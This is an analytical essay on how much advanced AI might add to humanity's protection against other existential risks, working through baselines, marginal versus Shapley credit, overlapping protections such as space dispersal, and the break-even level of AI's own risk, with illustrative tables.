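# How much would advanced AI add to humanity's protection against other existential risks?

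## What it means for AI to reduce existential risk, and compared with what

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic could pose one. People fear advanced artificial intelligence as another such threat, but also hope it will help defend against the others. On the hopeful view, a sufficiently capable AI could protect humanity so much that going without it would be dangerous too.

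The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: "sufficiently advanced AI could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". He suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, could advise governments on world-scale decisions, help them avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Bostrom denies that any option is free of risk. He compares humanity's choice to that of a heart patient who may die on the operating table, but whose untreated disease adds a little more danger every day.

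Others make the case more loosely. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of premises, attributes the following argument to five speakers: humanity faces threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change; superintelligent AI could identify and neutralise them; so AI can solve problems that are beyond people now. No step in the argument covers other ways of dealing with the same threats. If astronomers had already found a dangerous asteroid and a spacecraft had pushed it aside, a superintelligence would add no protection against it. How much AI would add therefore depends on how much danger would remain without it, and that takes some care to define.

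### Kinds of risk

A natural risk is an existential risk that arises without human action, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. An engineered risk comes from human technology, and the usual example is a pandemic started with a laboratory-made virus. AI is also a human technology, but it is clearer to count AI's own risk separately, meaning the probability that building or using advanced AI itself causes an existential catastrophe. Otherwise AI could get credit for solving problems it created. For example, an AI that helps researchers make other AI systems safe is valuable in a world that is building those systems anyway, but compared with a world that never builds them, it only offsets part of the risk that AI added.

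Most deaths have nothing to do with existential risk. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day. A cure for ageing would save an enormous number of lives, but it would not reduce the danger from asteroids. This distinction matters when reading *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because the paper weighs AI from the standpoint of people now alive and so gives their ordinary deaths a lot of weight. In the paper's online post, Bostrom says he originally planned a second analysis, of the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left it for future work.

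Risks also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example. If nobody works on deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk (or step risk) arises once, when humanity goes through a change, and the standard example is the introduction of superintelligence. Waiting always adds to exposure to a state risk, but it may make a transition either safer or more dangerous.

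State risks tend to be natural and transition risks tend to be engineered, but the categories don't match exactly. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) counts nuclear war as a state risk because its cumulative probability grows each year the weapons exist. The paper treats future technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, as further transitions that humanity might have to face with or without AI's help.

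### Total, counterfactual and marginal contribution

Suppose a smoke alarm wakes the household in 90 fires out of 100. If the house had no alarm before, waking them in those 90 fires is the alarm's total contribution, meaning the risk reduction it would achieve as the only protection.

If the same alarm is added to a house that already has one, it can help with at most the ten fires in 100 that the old alarm misses, however good it is. If the two alarms fail independently, the new one catches nine of those ten. Those nine in 100 are its marginal contribution, which is the further reduction in risk from one more step, given the protections already in place. The one fire in 100 that both alarms miss is the residual risk. But the alarms might not fail independently. If both run off the same circuit and the fire starts in the fuse box, both can fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause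 failure, and the second alarm may add almost nothing.

The counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happens with the alarm and what would most likely have happened without it. Suppose the landlord was going to fit a second alarm in April, but a tenant buys one in December. The tenant's alarm goes on working for years, but it changes the odds for only one winter, because the house would have had two alarms from April anyway.

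Arguments that AI would protect humanity tend to give its total contribution, which includes risk reductions that would have happened without it. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit human interests, would by definition be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. That may be so, but we can't tell from the definition how many of those risks would have shrunk by other means. McAleese goes on to consider a narrower question: how much the other risks would grow if superintelligence came a year later.

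*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how much risk AI developers should accept, recommends stating changes in risk in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. Likewise, if AI halved both the risk from asteroids and the risk from engineered pandemics, the two reductions could improve humanity's chance of survival by very different amounts.

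### Three senses of "marginal"

A marginal contribution is the effect of one more step, and people arguing about AI have at least three different steps in mind.

1. AI or no AI. The baseline, meaning the world that AI's effect is measured against, is one in which nobody ever builds advanced AI and every other protection carries on.
2. More capable AI rather than today's. The baseline contains the AI systems that people already have, along with whatever they learn to do with them.
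3. AI sooner rather than later. The baseline contains the same advanced AI, arriving at a later date.

Bostrom's paper starts with one of these comparisons, between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, then moves to another by observing that the real decision may be about when to launch. The two comparisons can give very different answers. If AI is delayed rather than never launched, most of its protection is only delayed too, and the harm from waiting is limited to the years in between, plus any irreversible disaster in those years.

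Most of the proposals now under discussion concern when superintelligence should arrive. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040 because it believes people can slow its arrival but cannot prevent it. When this delay is compared with no delay, the effects of superintelligence on humanity after 2040 appear on both sides and cancel out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt before anyone trains dangerous systems, and advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

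"Sooner" shows that the order of events matters, which the other two senses hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes challenges that may arrive before AI is able to help with them. For example, people might use AI of middling ability to seize control of a country, and a later superintelligence could hardly restore the balance of power if those same people controlled it. Bringing the whole sequence forward by five years would bring the seizure forward as well. The paper also gives an example in which the protection comes from delaying the challenge. An agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now would leave time to use superintelligence to help decide how to govern space.

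Specific protective tools may be easier to speed up than AI as a whole. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that nobody is likely to bring a key application forward by decades, since companies will build most valuable things soon after they become feasible. Commercially obvious applications might arrive weeks or months earlier, and neglected ones many months or even years earlier. That could still matter if it put a defence in place before the corresponding weapon.

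### What belongs in the baseline

The baseline should contain every protection that would exist without the AI in question. Telescope surveys catalogue asteroids that pass near Earth, and spacecraft can change an asteroid's course. Public health measures such as disease surveillance, vaccines and isolation of the sick protect against natural pathogens and, perhaps less well, engineered ones. Arms control includes treaties, inspections and the hotlines that let nuclear powers clear up a false alarm. Refuges, such as stocked shelters or remote communities able to feed themselves, may keep some people alive through a catastrophe, though they don't prevent one. Dispersal, which means spreading humanity over several self-sufficient settlements, usually on different planets, would do the same on a larger scale.

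AI belongs on the list too. Software for today's AI can run on ordinary data centres, and Forethought describes specialised applications that would screen orders for synthetic viruses, detect an outbreak early enough to contain it, or check compliance with a treaty without revealing a country's secrets. If a specialised tool could do one of these jobs, that job is not a reason to build superintelligence. But Forethought also expects broad AI progress to drive many such applications. If we choose a baseline that freezes general AI at its present level and still assumes excellent specialised tools, we have to explain how those tools would be developed.

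Each of these protections counts towards the baseline only in proportion to the chance that it will exist by the date in question. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars does not exist, so it adds nothing to a baseline for 2030, but it might add a lot to one for 2200. The baseline also depends on how the dangers change. Bostrom expects existential risk without superintelligence to rise as other powerful technologies emerge, and suggests that specialised AI could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise tensions enough to cause a major war. Today's AI may therefore increase or reduce the risk that remains for a stronger AI to address.

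The baseline for judging advanced AI has to include the AI that already exists. Comparing today's world with one that has no AI is useful for asking what AI has changed so far, but no decision made in late 2026 could bring that world back. People use capable systems across the economy, and developers have released some of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and their makers cannot recall. A treaty signed tomorrow could stop stronger systems from being built, but the copies already in circulation would remain. It still makes sense to compare a future with superintelligence to one without it, as long as the one without it includes today's AI.

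Developers face the same problem when they assess harm. They often measure a model's marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into "pre-AI" ones, with technology at roughly its 2023 level, and "post-AI" ones, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that companies are inconsistent about which they use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses a post-AI baseline for open-weight releases, by which a model that only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little risk.

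If a company discounts the danger of its new model because rivals sell something similar, then by the same reasoning the model adds little protection. The company cannot credit the model with all the protection AI provides against pandemics.

Post-AI baselines can hide cumulative change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release looks like a small step from the last while the absolute risk climbs unnoticed. Benefits can also build up unnoticed, since ten models that each add a little protection may together add a lot. Applying the pre-AI baseline to one model after another overstates what each contributes, because every model gets credit for all of AI's progress since 2023. A government deciding whether to permit the next model needs the post-AI baseline, because it needs to know what that model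 adds. The pre-AI baseline is more useful for judging AI as a whole, as a historian might.

AI's counterfactual contribution also depends on who is deciding whether to build it. If one company abstains, another may build much the same system a few months later, so a single company's counterfactual contribution to both protection and danger is small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this reasoning can lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to. A treaty among all the leading countries would change far more than one company's decision, so the contribution at stake is much larger.

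### Evidence for each part of the estimate

The estimate requires several kinds of evidence. For natural risks, we can estimate the size of the hazard from craters, volcanic deposits and fossils, which record how often disasters struck before anyone could prevent them. But these records don't show how a society with telescopes and vaccines would fare. Engineering tests and the record of past programmes provide some evidence of that. For protections that nobody has built, such as settlements on other planets, we can only analyse which disasters could reach every settlement at once.

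Engineered risks have too short a history to give a reliable frequency, so researchers ask experts for probabilities. But it is hard to know what the experts have already allowed for. Someone who estimates the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century has presumably taken treaties and deterrence into account. If so, the estimate is of the residual risk, and subtracting the effect of treaties again would count them twice. The expert may also have assumed help from advanced AI. McAleese notes that the philosopher Toby Ord already assumed a serious effort to reduce the risk from AI itself when he estimated it. Forecasts of the same risk with and without a particular AI capability are more useful here, though they are still judgements.

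Researchers can partly measure what present AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which focuses on harm, has analysts first estimate the risk without AI and then the "uplift" from AI. It estimates uplift mainly from benchmarks, standardised sets of tasks that are cheap to run but give only indirect evidence. So far, too few real incidents involving AI have been reported to support much statistical analysis. Controlled trials measure uplift more directly, because the group without AI serves as the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" can refer to beneficial gains as well as dangerous ones, but avoids it as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A trial can establish that a team with AI designs a vaccine faster than a team without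 it, but not whether the faster design would have stopped a pandemic, which also depends on factories, distribution and public trust.

AI that does not exist yet cannot be tested, so estimates of its contribution rest on arguments about what it could do that other tools could not, and on mathematical models, including Bostrom's, that compare the danger of waiting with the danger of launching too early.

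## How overlapping protections change AI's contribution

A second smoke alarm adds little protection if the first already detects most fires, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Let p be the probability that a particular catastrophe happens within a given period, such as a century, without AI or other protections. The other protections remove a share d of that risk, which leaves p·(1−d). AI then removes a share a of the remaining risk, which is a reduction of a·p·(1−d).

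- AI's total contribution, as the only protection, is p·a.
- AI's marginal contribution, on top of the others, is p·(1−d)·a.
- The residual risk, with everything in place, is p·(1−d)·(1−a).

Multiplying the shares makes sense when a catastrophe has to get past one barrier after another. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in depth against human extinction*, describe three barriers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and resilience, which keeps humanity from dying out after a global catastrophe. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is the product of the three chances of failure. Halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction, as Cotton-Barratt explains in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*. The same improvement removes fewer percentage points of risk when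 the other barriers are strong, because the risk being halved is already smaller.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose natural risk is 0.01% a century, the Toby Ord estimate that McAleese uses, and engineered risk is 8%, a stand-in for expert forecasts. Suppose also that dispersal removes 90% of the natural risk but only 30% of the engineered risk, because people can carry weapons and pathogens between planets, and that AI removes 80% of whatever remains. The example leaves out the risk from AI itself, which counts against these benefits.

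| World | Natural risk | Engineered risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 0.01% | 8% | 8.01% |
| Dispersal only | 0.001% | 5.6% | 5.601% |
| AI only | 0.002% | 1.6% | 1.602% |
| Both | 0.0002% | 1.12% | 1.1202% |

Without dispersal, AI lowers the summed risk from 8.01% to about 1.6%, a total contribution of about 6.4 percentage points. With dispersal, AI lowers it from 5.6% to about 1.1%, a marginal contribution of about 4.5 points. For natural risk alone, dispersal reduces AI's contribution to a tenth, from 0.008 points to 0.0008.

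That tenfold fall barely changes the overall figure because natural risk was already so small. Almost all of the drop from 6.4 to 4.5 comes from engineered risk, even though dispersal is much less effective there, so the estimate of dispersal's effect on engineered risk needs the most care. If dispersal removed 10% of that risk rather than 30%, AI's marginal contribution would be nearly 5.8 points. That 1.3-point change is about 160 times the total amount by which AI could reduce natural risk in this example.

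Each additional protection adds a factor to the formula. If better vaccines and disease surveillance halve the engineered risk that remains after dispersal, AI's contribution to reducing that risk also halves, from 4.5 points to 2.2.

### Who gets the credit, and what to decide

Together, AI and dispersal lower the engineered risk by 6.88 percentage points, from 8% to 1.12%. If we count AI first, we credit it with 6.4 of those points and dispersal with 0.48. If we count dispersal first, we credit it with 2.4 and AI with 4.48. The difference of 1.92 points (p·a·d in the formula) is the risk from catastrophes that either protection alone would have stopped, which we credit to whichever protection we count first.

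The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, resolves this by averaging each protection's contribution over all possible orders. AI gets (6.4 + 4.48)/2, or about 5.4 points, and dispersal gets (2.4 + 0.48)/2, or about 1.4. With two protections, this splits the overlap equally. For natural risk, the same method gives dispersal the larger share, 0.0054 points to AI's 0.0044.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommended this measure to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They usually measure impact counterfactually, and Sempere objects that individual counterfactual impacts may not add up to the total. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and each would have done so without the other, so neither has any counterfactual impact. If two donors jointly fund a project worth 15 units that neither could fund alone, each has a counterfactual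 impact of 15, and the sum is 30, twice the project's worth. Shapley values always add up to the total, give equal credit to participants who contribute equally, and don't depend on who acted first.

The same thing can happen with protections. If AI and dispersal each completely eliminated some risk, each would have a marginal contribution of zero because the other would still eliminate it, but removing both would bring the whole risk back.

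Even so, a share of the credit can be a bad guide to action. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) illustrated this in *Reasons and Persons* with a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift that saves the miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. Going elsewhere saves more people, because the miners will survive either way. Splitting the credit equally seems to favour joining, since each of the five rescuers would be credited with 20 lives, but ten people would then die needlessly.

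In Parfit's second case, dividing the credit undervalues a person's contribution instead of overvaluing it. Saving a hundred lives takes all four available people, and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere. That person's share of the credit for the joint rescue is only 25 lives, which favors leaving, but leaving would save 50 people and let a hundred die. In both cases, the right choice comes from comparing the outcomes of each action.

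*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) repeats Parfit's argument, with the concession that several people's counterfactual credits can add up to more than the good they did together. One reader replied that dividing a fixed amount of credit is a different task from choosing an action. That distinction resolves much of the dispute for AI as well. If dispersal will go ahead regardless, a government deciding whether to build advanced AI should use 4.5 points. The Shapley figure of 5.4 might help a historian divide credit afterwards, but using it for the government's decision would count 0.9 points of protection that dispersal provides anyway as AI's contribution.

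AI's expected contribution would also be 5.4 if dispersal had an even chance of existing, because that is halfway between 6.4 and 4.5. With a 10% chance of dispersal, it would be 6.2. The expected contribution depends on how likely dispersal is, whereas the Shapley value gives both orders equal weight regardless.

### When nobody has committed yet

Marginal contributions are harder to use when the other protections depend on decisions people have yet to make. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an online post, describes three hypothetical teams developing vaccines against the same disease, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If each weighs only that 12.5% against its costs, all three may give up, even when one vaccine would have been well worth paying for.

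A reader of the post replied that the 12.5% figure assumes the other two teams will try. If they might not, each team contributes more, and a team working alone adds the full 50%. The same problem could arise with AI and dispersal. If the planners of a Mars settlement stop work because they expect AI to handle the danger, and governments halt AI because they expect settlements to handle it, the engineered risk in the example stays at 8%.

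Parfit's solution for such cases is to consider sets of actions as well as single ones. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shot changes the outcome given the other, but together they cause the death. For protections, this means comparing all four worlds in the table, including their costs, and choosing the best combination.

Shapley values don't reliably identify that combination. In the discussion of the vaccine example, the same reader supposed that success is worth 8 units and each team costs 2. The average net gain is then 2 units with one team or two, but only 1 with three, because the third team adds 1 unit of value and costs 2. Yet if three teams are deciding, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit after costs, so all three would be funded under a rule of joining whenever that value is positive. Another participant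 replied that each team should compare its Shapley value per unit of cost with that of its other options. That would keep the third team out only if it had a better option.

The Shapley value also depends on how we divide up the participants. Sempere gives the example of a charity whose reminders persuade 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if we count the government as one participant, but only about 45,000 if we count it as ten agencies that are all necessary. Likewise, if dispersal works only when two settlements both succeed, and we count them separately, AI's Shapley value for engineered risk rises from 5.4 to nearly 5.8 points, although the danger and the protection are unchanged. AI's marginal contribution once both settlements exist is still 4.5 points.

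### Protections against different risks

Protections against the same risk are substitutes, because the more of the risk one removes, the less is left for the others to remove. But protections against different risks are complements, because avoiding one catastrophe is worth more when the others are unlikely. For example, deflecting an asteroid does little for humanity's long-run survival if a pandemic is about to kill everyone anyway.

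Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of 50% each. Its chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one risk raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points, which is more than the two separate gains combined. In general, cutting one risk by x raises the chance of survival by x multiplied by the chance of surviving the other risks.

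*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a less obvious case. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% of 80%). In the study's first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three such risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole plans, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of asking them to judge projects one at a time.

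At the levels of risk in the worked example, the effect is small. When engineered risk is 8%, removing 0.008 points of natural risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.92 times that amount. If AI has already lowered engineered risk to 1.6%, the multiplier rises to 0.984, making the same protection worth about 7% more. By comparison, dispersal cut the value of AI's protection against natural risk by 90%. Elga, discussing the study online, agreed that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. Adding up percentage points, as the table does, is accurate enough for such risks.

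The interaction becomes much stronger over many centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, assumes that humanity faces the same total risk r every century until a catastrophe ends its history. Over a very long period, humanity can expect to complete about (1−r)/r centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. Preventing one catastrophe adds little to humanity's expected future if another is likely to follow soon. Thorstad applies this to an existing estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by a relative 1%. On one set of assumptions, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved when total risk is 1% a century, but $7,100 to $20,000 when it is 20%.

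Thorstad's measure, the expected length of humanity's future, also changes the result for AI and dispersal. If the risks in the table recurred every century and both protections lasted, AI alone would raise the expected future from about 11 centuries to 61, a gain of 50. With dispersal in place, AI would raise it from about 17 centuries to 88, a gain of 71. The gain is larger because AI cuts the yearly risk to about a fifth either way, and dividing a smaller risk by five adds more time. The two protections are therefore complements by this measure. They are still substitutes when we measure the risk removed this century, because dispersal leaves fewer percentage points for AI to remove.

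The second result relies heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant for thousands of years. Thorstad mentions the rival "Time of Perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If that is right, the length of the future depends mostly on getting through the present danger, and percentage points of near-term risk are again the more useful measure.

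Catastrophes that leave survivors can interact in the opposite way. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives the example of a disaster that is certain to halve future consumption. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it, or 40% if a second disaster of the same size is also coming, because people who are already poorer suffer more from a further loss. Averting the second disaster therefore makes averting the first less valuable. Society would give up 60% to avert both, rather than twice 40%, and if each costs 35% to avert, it does best to avert only one. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves nobody to be poorer. AI's protection against wars and pandemics that do enormous damage without ending humanity's prospects therefore needs a separate estimate.

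### When protections are not independent

The formula assumes that AI is equally likely to stop a catastrophe whether or not dispersal would have stopped it. The real overlap could be larger or smaller. In the example, AI alone would prevent 80% of the engineered risk and dispersal alone would prevent 30%. If AI would also stop everything that dispersal stops, its marginal contribution falls to p·(a−d), or 4 points. If the two overlap as little as possible, AI stops everything that dispersal misses, and its marginal contribution rises to p·(1−d), or 5.6 points. The formula's estimate of 4.5 points lies between these limits.

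For natural risk, AI could add between 0 and 0.001 points of protection. It would add nothing if it could stop only disasters that a dispersed humanity would survive anyway. To narrow such ranges, we would need to know which disasters each protection stops, as well as how many.

AI might also change how much dispersal there is. McAleese mentions two ways in which an aligned superintelligence could reduce natural risk: it could devise protective technology, or it could colonise space so that civilisation would outlast the Earth. The second is dispersal. If AI raises dispersal's share from d to a larger share e, its marginal contribution becomes

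p·(1−d)·a + p·(e−d)·(1−a).

The first part is the old formula, and the second is the effect of the extra dispersal on the risk that AI doesn't remove directly. If AI raised dispersal's effect on engineered risk from 30% to 50%, its contribution would grow from 4.5 points to 4.8. If no settlement would exist without AI, d would be zero, and AI would account for all 6.9 points that the two protections achieve together, compared with 6.4 points if AI were the only protection.

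This adjustment can easily lead to double counting. If someone's estimate that AI removes 80% of a risk already includes the protection from planets AI would help settle, that protection belongs in e and has to be removed from a. The second term can also be negative. If spending on AI drew engineers and money away from settlement, so that dispersal removed only 10% of the engineered risk instead of 30%, AI's contribution would fall to about 4.2 points.

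A common-cause failure would defeat both protections at once. For example, if settlements ran their air and water on the same AI systems that guard the Earth against attack, anyone who sabotaged those systems would disable both protections. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a wider group of dangers they call risk factors, which are events or conditions that weaken humanity's defences without directly threatening extinction. If c is the share of catastrophes in which both protections fail together, and the original formula holds for the rest, AI's marginal contribution is p·(1−c)·(1−d)·a and the residual risk is p·[c + (1−c)·(1−d)·(1−a)].

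With c at 10%, AI's contribution against engineered risk falls by a tenth, from 4.5 points to 4.0, and the residual risk rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. Residual natural risk rises nearly sixfold, from the 0.0002% achieved by two strong, independent protections to about 0.0012% with the shared failure. Making the AI or the settlements more reliable in ordinary circumstances would hardly lower that figure, since most of it comes from cases where both fail together. Giving the settlements life support that works without the AI would lower it much more.

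## Why cost-benefit comparisons use the marginal contribution

In the worked example, AI removes about 6.4 percentage points of risk if it is the only protection and about 4.5 points if dispersal already exists. Whether either reduction justifies building advanced AI depends on the costs of building it, including the danger from the AI itself. Economists consider a step worth taking if its added benefit exceeds its added cost. We count costs the same way as benefits, so we leave out any that people would bear anyway.

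Few people would dispute that cost-benefit comparisons should use the marginal contribution, but it is easy to use an average or a total instead. A programme's average cost is its total cost divided by everything it achieves. If the early stages achieve a lot cheaply, the average can stay low long after further stages have stopped being worth their cost.

### The sixth stool test

Health economists often illustrate this with screening for bowel cancer. The American Cancer Society had endorsed a procedure that tests six stool samples from each person for hidden blood. *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?* (Neuhauser and Lewicki, 1975) calculates what each test would add among 10,000 people, about 72 of whom had cancer. It assumes that each test detects 11 in 12 of the cancers not yet found. The first test then finds 66 cancers, and the second finds between five and six more. The sixth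 adds about 0.0003 of a case, or one more cancer in several thousand groups of this size.

The six tests together cost about $176,000, or a seemingly reasonable $2,451 for each cancer found. The sixth test alone costs about $13,000 and finds only 0.0003 of an additional case, or roughly $47 million per additional cancer. The same $13,000 would pay for first tests for about 1,700 unscreened people, which would find about 11 cancers.

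The $47 million figure became famous, but Brown and Burrows (1990), in *The Sixth Stool Guaiac Test*, rejected one of its assumptions, that the tests miss cancers independently of one another. Repeated tests may all miss a tumour that bleeds very little.

An invented example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose each test catches 98% of most cancers but only 35% of a hard-to-detect tenth. A single test still finds about 11 in 12 overall. After five tests, nearly all the remaining cancers are hard to detect, and the sixth test finds about 0.3 of a case, over a thousand times more than if the tests were independent. If the costs stay the same, each additional cancer costs about $45,000 to find. If instead the cancers missed by the first test never bled, the later tests would find nothing. Yet the average cost per cancer found stays between about $2,450 and $2,700 in all three cases.

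The marginal figure is the right one to use, but it is much harder to estimate than the average. This is also true of protection against existential risk. We might know fairly well how many dangerous asteroids an AI system could find by itself and still be badly wrong about how many it would add to an existing survey. If it searched the survey's telescope images, it would miss the same asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun. If it designed a telescope that could see those asteroids, it might add far more than we would estimate by assuming that its detections were independent of the survey's.

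### AI's own risk as the cost

AI's own risk and its protection both change humanity's chance of survival, so we can compare them directly and work out how dangerous AI could be before it did more harm than good. Let r₀ be the risk from everything else without AI, r₁ the risk from everything else with AI, and x AI's own risk. Without AI, humanity's chance of surviving the century is 1 − r₀. With AI, humanity has to survive both the AI and the other dangers that remain, so its chance is (1 − x)(1 − r₁). The two chances are equal when

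x = 1 − (1 − r₀)/(1 − r₁) = (r₀ − r₁)/(1 − r₁).

This is the break-even risk. If AI is more dangerous than that, building it lowers the chance of survival. The figures from the worked example give these results.

| Risks counted | Dispersal | Survival without AI | Survival with AI, before its own risk | Break-even AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and engineered | No | 91.99% | 98.40% | 6.5% |
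| Natural and engineered | Yes | 94.40% | 98.88% | 4.5% |
| Natural only | No | 99.99% | 99.998% | 0.008% |
| Natural only | Yes | 99.999% | 99.9998% | 0.0008% |

The break-even risk is slightly higher than AI's contribution (6.5% compared with 6.4 percentage points in the first row) because an AI catastrophe deprives humanity of its future only if humanity would have survived the other risks. When the risks are small, the two figures are almost equal.

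Protection against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural disease would justify building AI on its own only if AI's own risk were below 1 in 12,500, or 1 in 125,000 once dispersal was in place. Published estimates are far higher. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. It also cites Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the next century, which combines a 50% chance that people build human-level AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The 20% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to build it.

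If AI carried a 5% risk, which falls between the first two break-even figures, it would improve humanity's chances without dispersal but worsen them with it. Someone who left dispersal out of the calculation could therefore make the wrong decision even with a perfect estimate of AI's danger. The 8% engineered risk in the example is only a stand-in, so the result doesn't establish whether real AI would improve humanity's chances.

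The comparison must also use the marginal risk from AI. Suppose one AI system removes 80% of the 8% engineered risk and carries a 3% risk of its own, while a more capable system would remove 90% and carry a 5% risk. Leaving natural risk aside, humanity's chance of survival is 92% with neither system, 95.4% with the first and 94.2% with the second. The more capable system is better than no AI, but choosing it over the first adds two percentage points of risk to remove 0.8, so it fails the rule.

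The break-even risk is based only on humanity's chance of survival. People who also value the cures or wealth AI might produce would accept a higher risk, and people who could wait for a safer version might accept only a lower one.

### Projects too large to judge singly

Most protections cost money rather than chances of survival, but Martin and Pindyck show that the largest projects still can't be chosen by comparing each one's benefit with its cost separately and funding all that come out ahead. In their example of two disasters that would each halve future consumption, it is worth averting either one alone, but not both.

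Consumption is 1 today, and welfare in each of two periods is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor. If both disasters strike, later consumption falls to a quarter, and total welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one disaster for free would leave later consumption at a half and raise total welfare to −3, while averting both would raise it to −2. Willingness to pay is the share of consumption society could give up in both periods without ending up below −5. That share is 40% for averting one disaster, since −3/0.6 = −5, and 60% for averting both, since −2/0.4 = −5.

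Averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Averting one therefore leaves welfare at −3/0.65, or about −4.62. Averting both leaves people with 65% of 65% of their consumption, or about 42%, and lowers welfare to −4.73. That is still better than doing nothing, so a government that looked only at the total would approve both projects. But the second isn't worth its cost, because after paying for the first, society would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption for the second, which is less than the 35% required.

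Economists also use "marginal" to describe a project too small to affect the rest of the economy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for these projects, such as a dam that protects one valley. But a project that takes a third of everyone's consumption changes how much people can afford to lose on anything else, so its value depends on which other projects go ahead.

Martin and Pindyck's full model has many kinds of catastrophe, each of which can strike repeatedly at random. In welfare terms, the benefits of averting them add up while the costs multiply, so each project that society adopts increases the benefit the next one must have to be worthwhile. Starting with the most valuable project can therefore miss the best plan. In one example, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of the other two costs 20% and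 is worth 37.5%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, and averting all three would be better still. But the best plan is to avert only the two cheaper ones. Once society has paid for those, averting the first is worth only about 31% of the remaining consumption, less than the third it would cost.

Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. If society faces dozens of small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%, then each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. With moderate risk aversion, however, society should avert only about 17 of them.

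Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to rough numbers for seven real threats: a major pandemic, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With moderate risk aversion, the separate values of averting each threat sum to about 46% of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 34%. Averting all seven would cost about 16%, well below the total benefit, but the best choice is to avert only five, leaving out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger risk aversion, the best choice includes climate catastrophe, because its expected damage is so large, and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that some of these inputs are speculative.

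We therefore can't value AI's protection by adding up what people would pay to avoid each disaster it might prevent. We also can't evaluate a very expensive alternative, as a self-sufficient Mars settlement might be, without deciding what else society will pay for.

### Danger in the background

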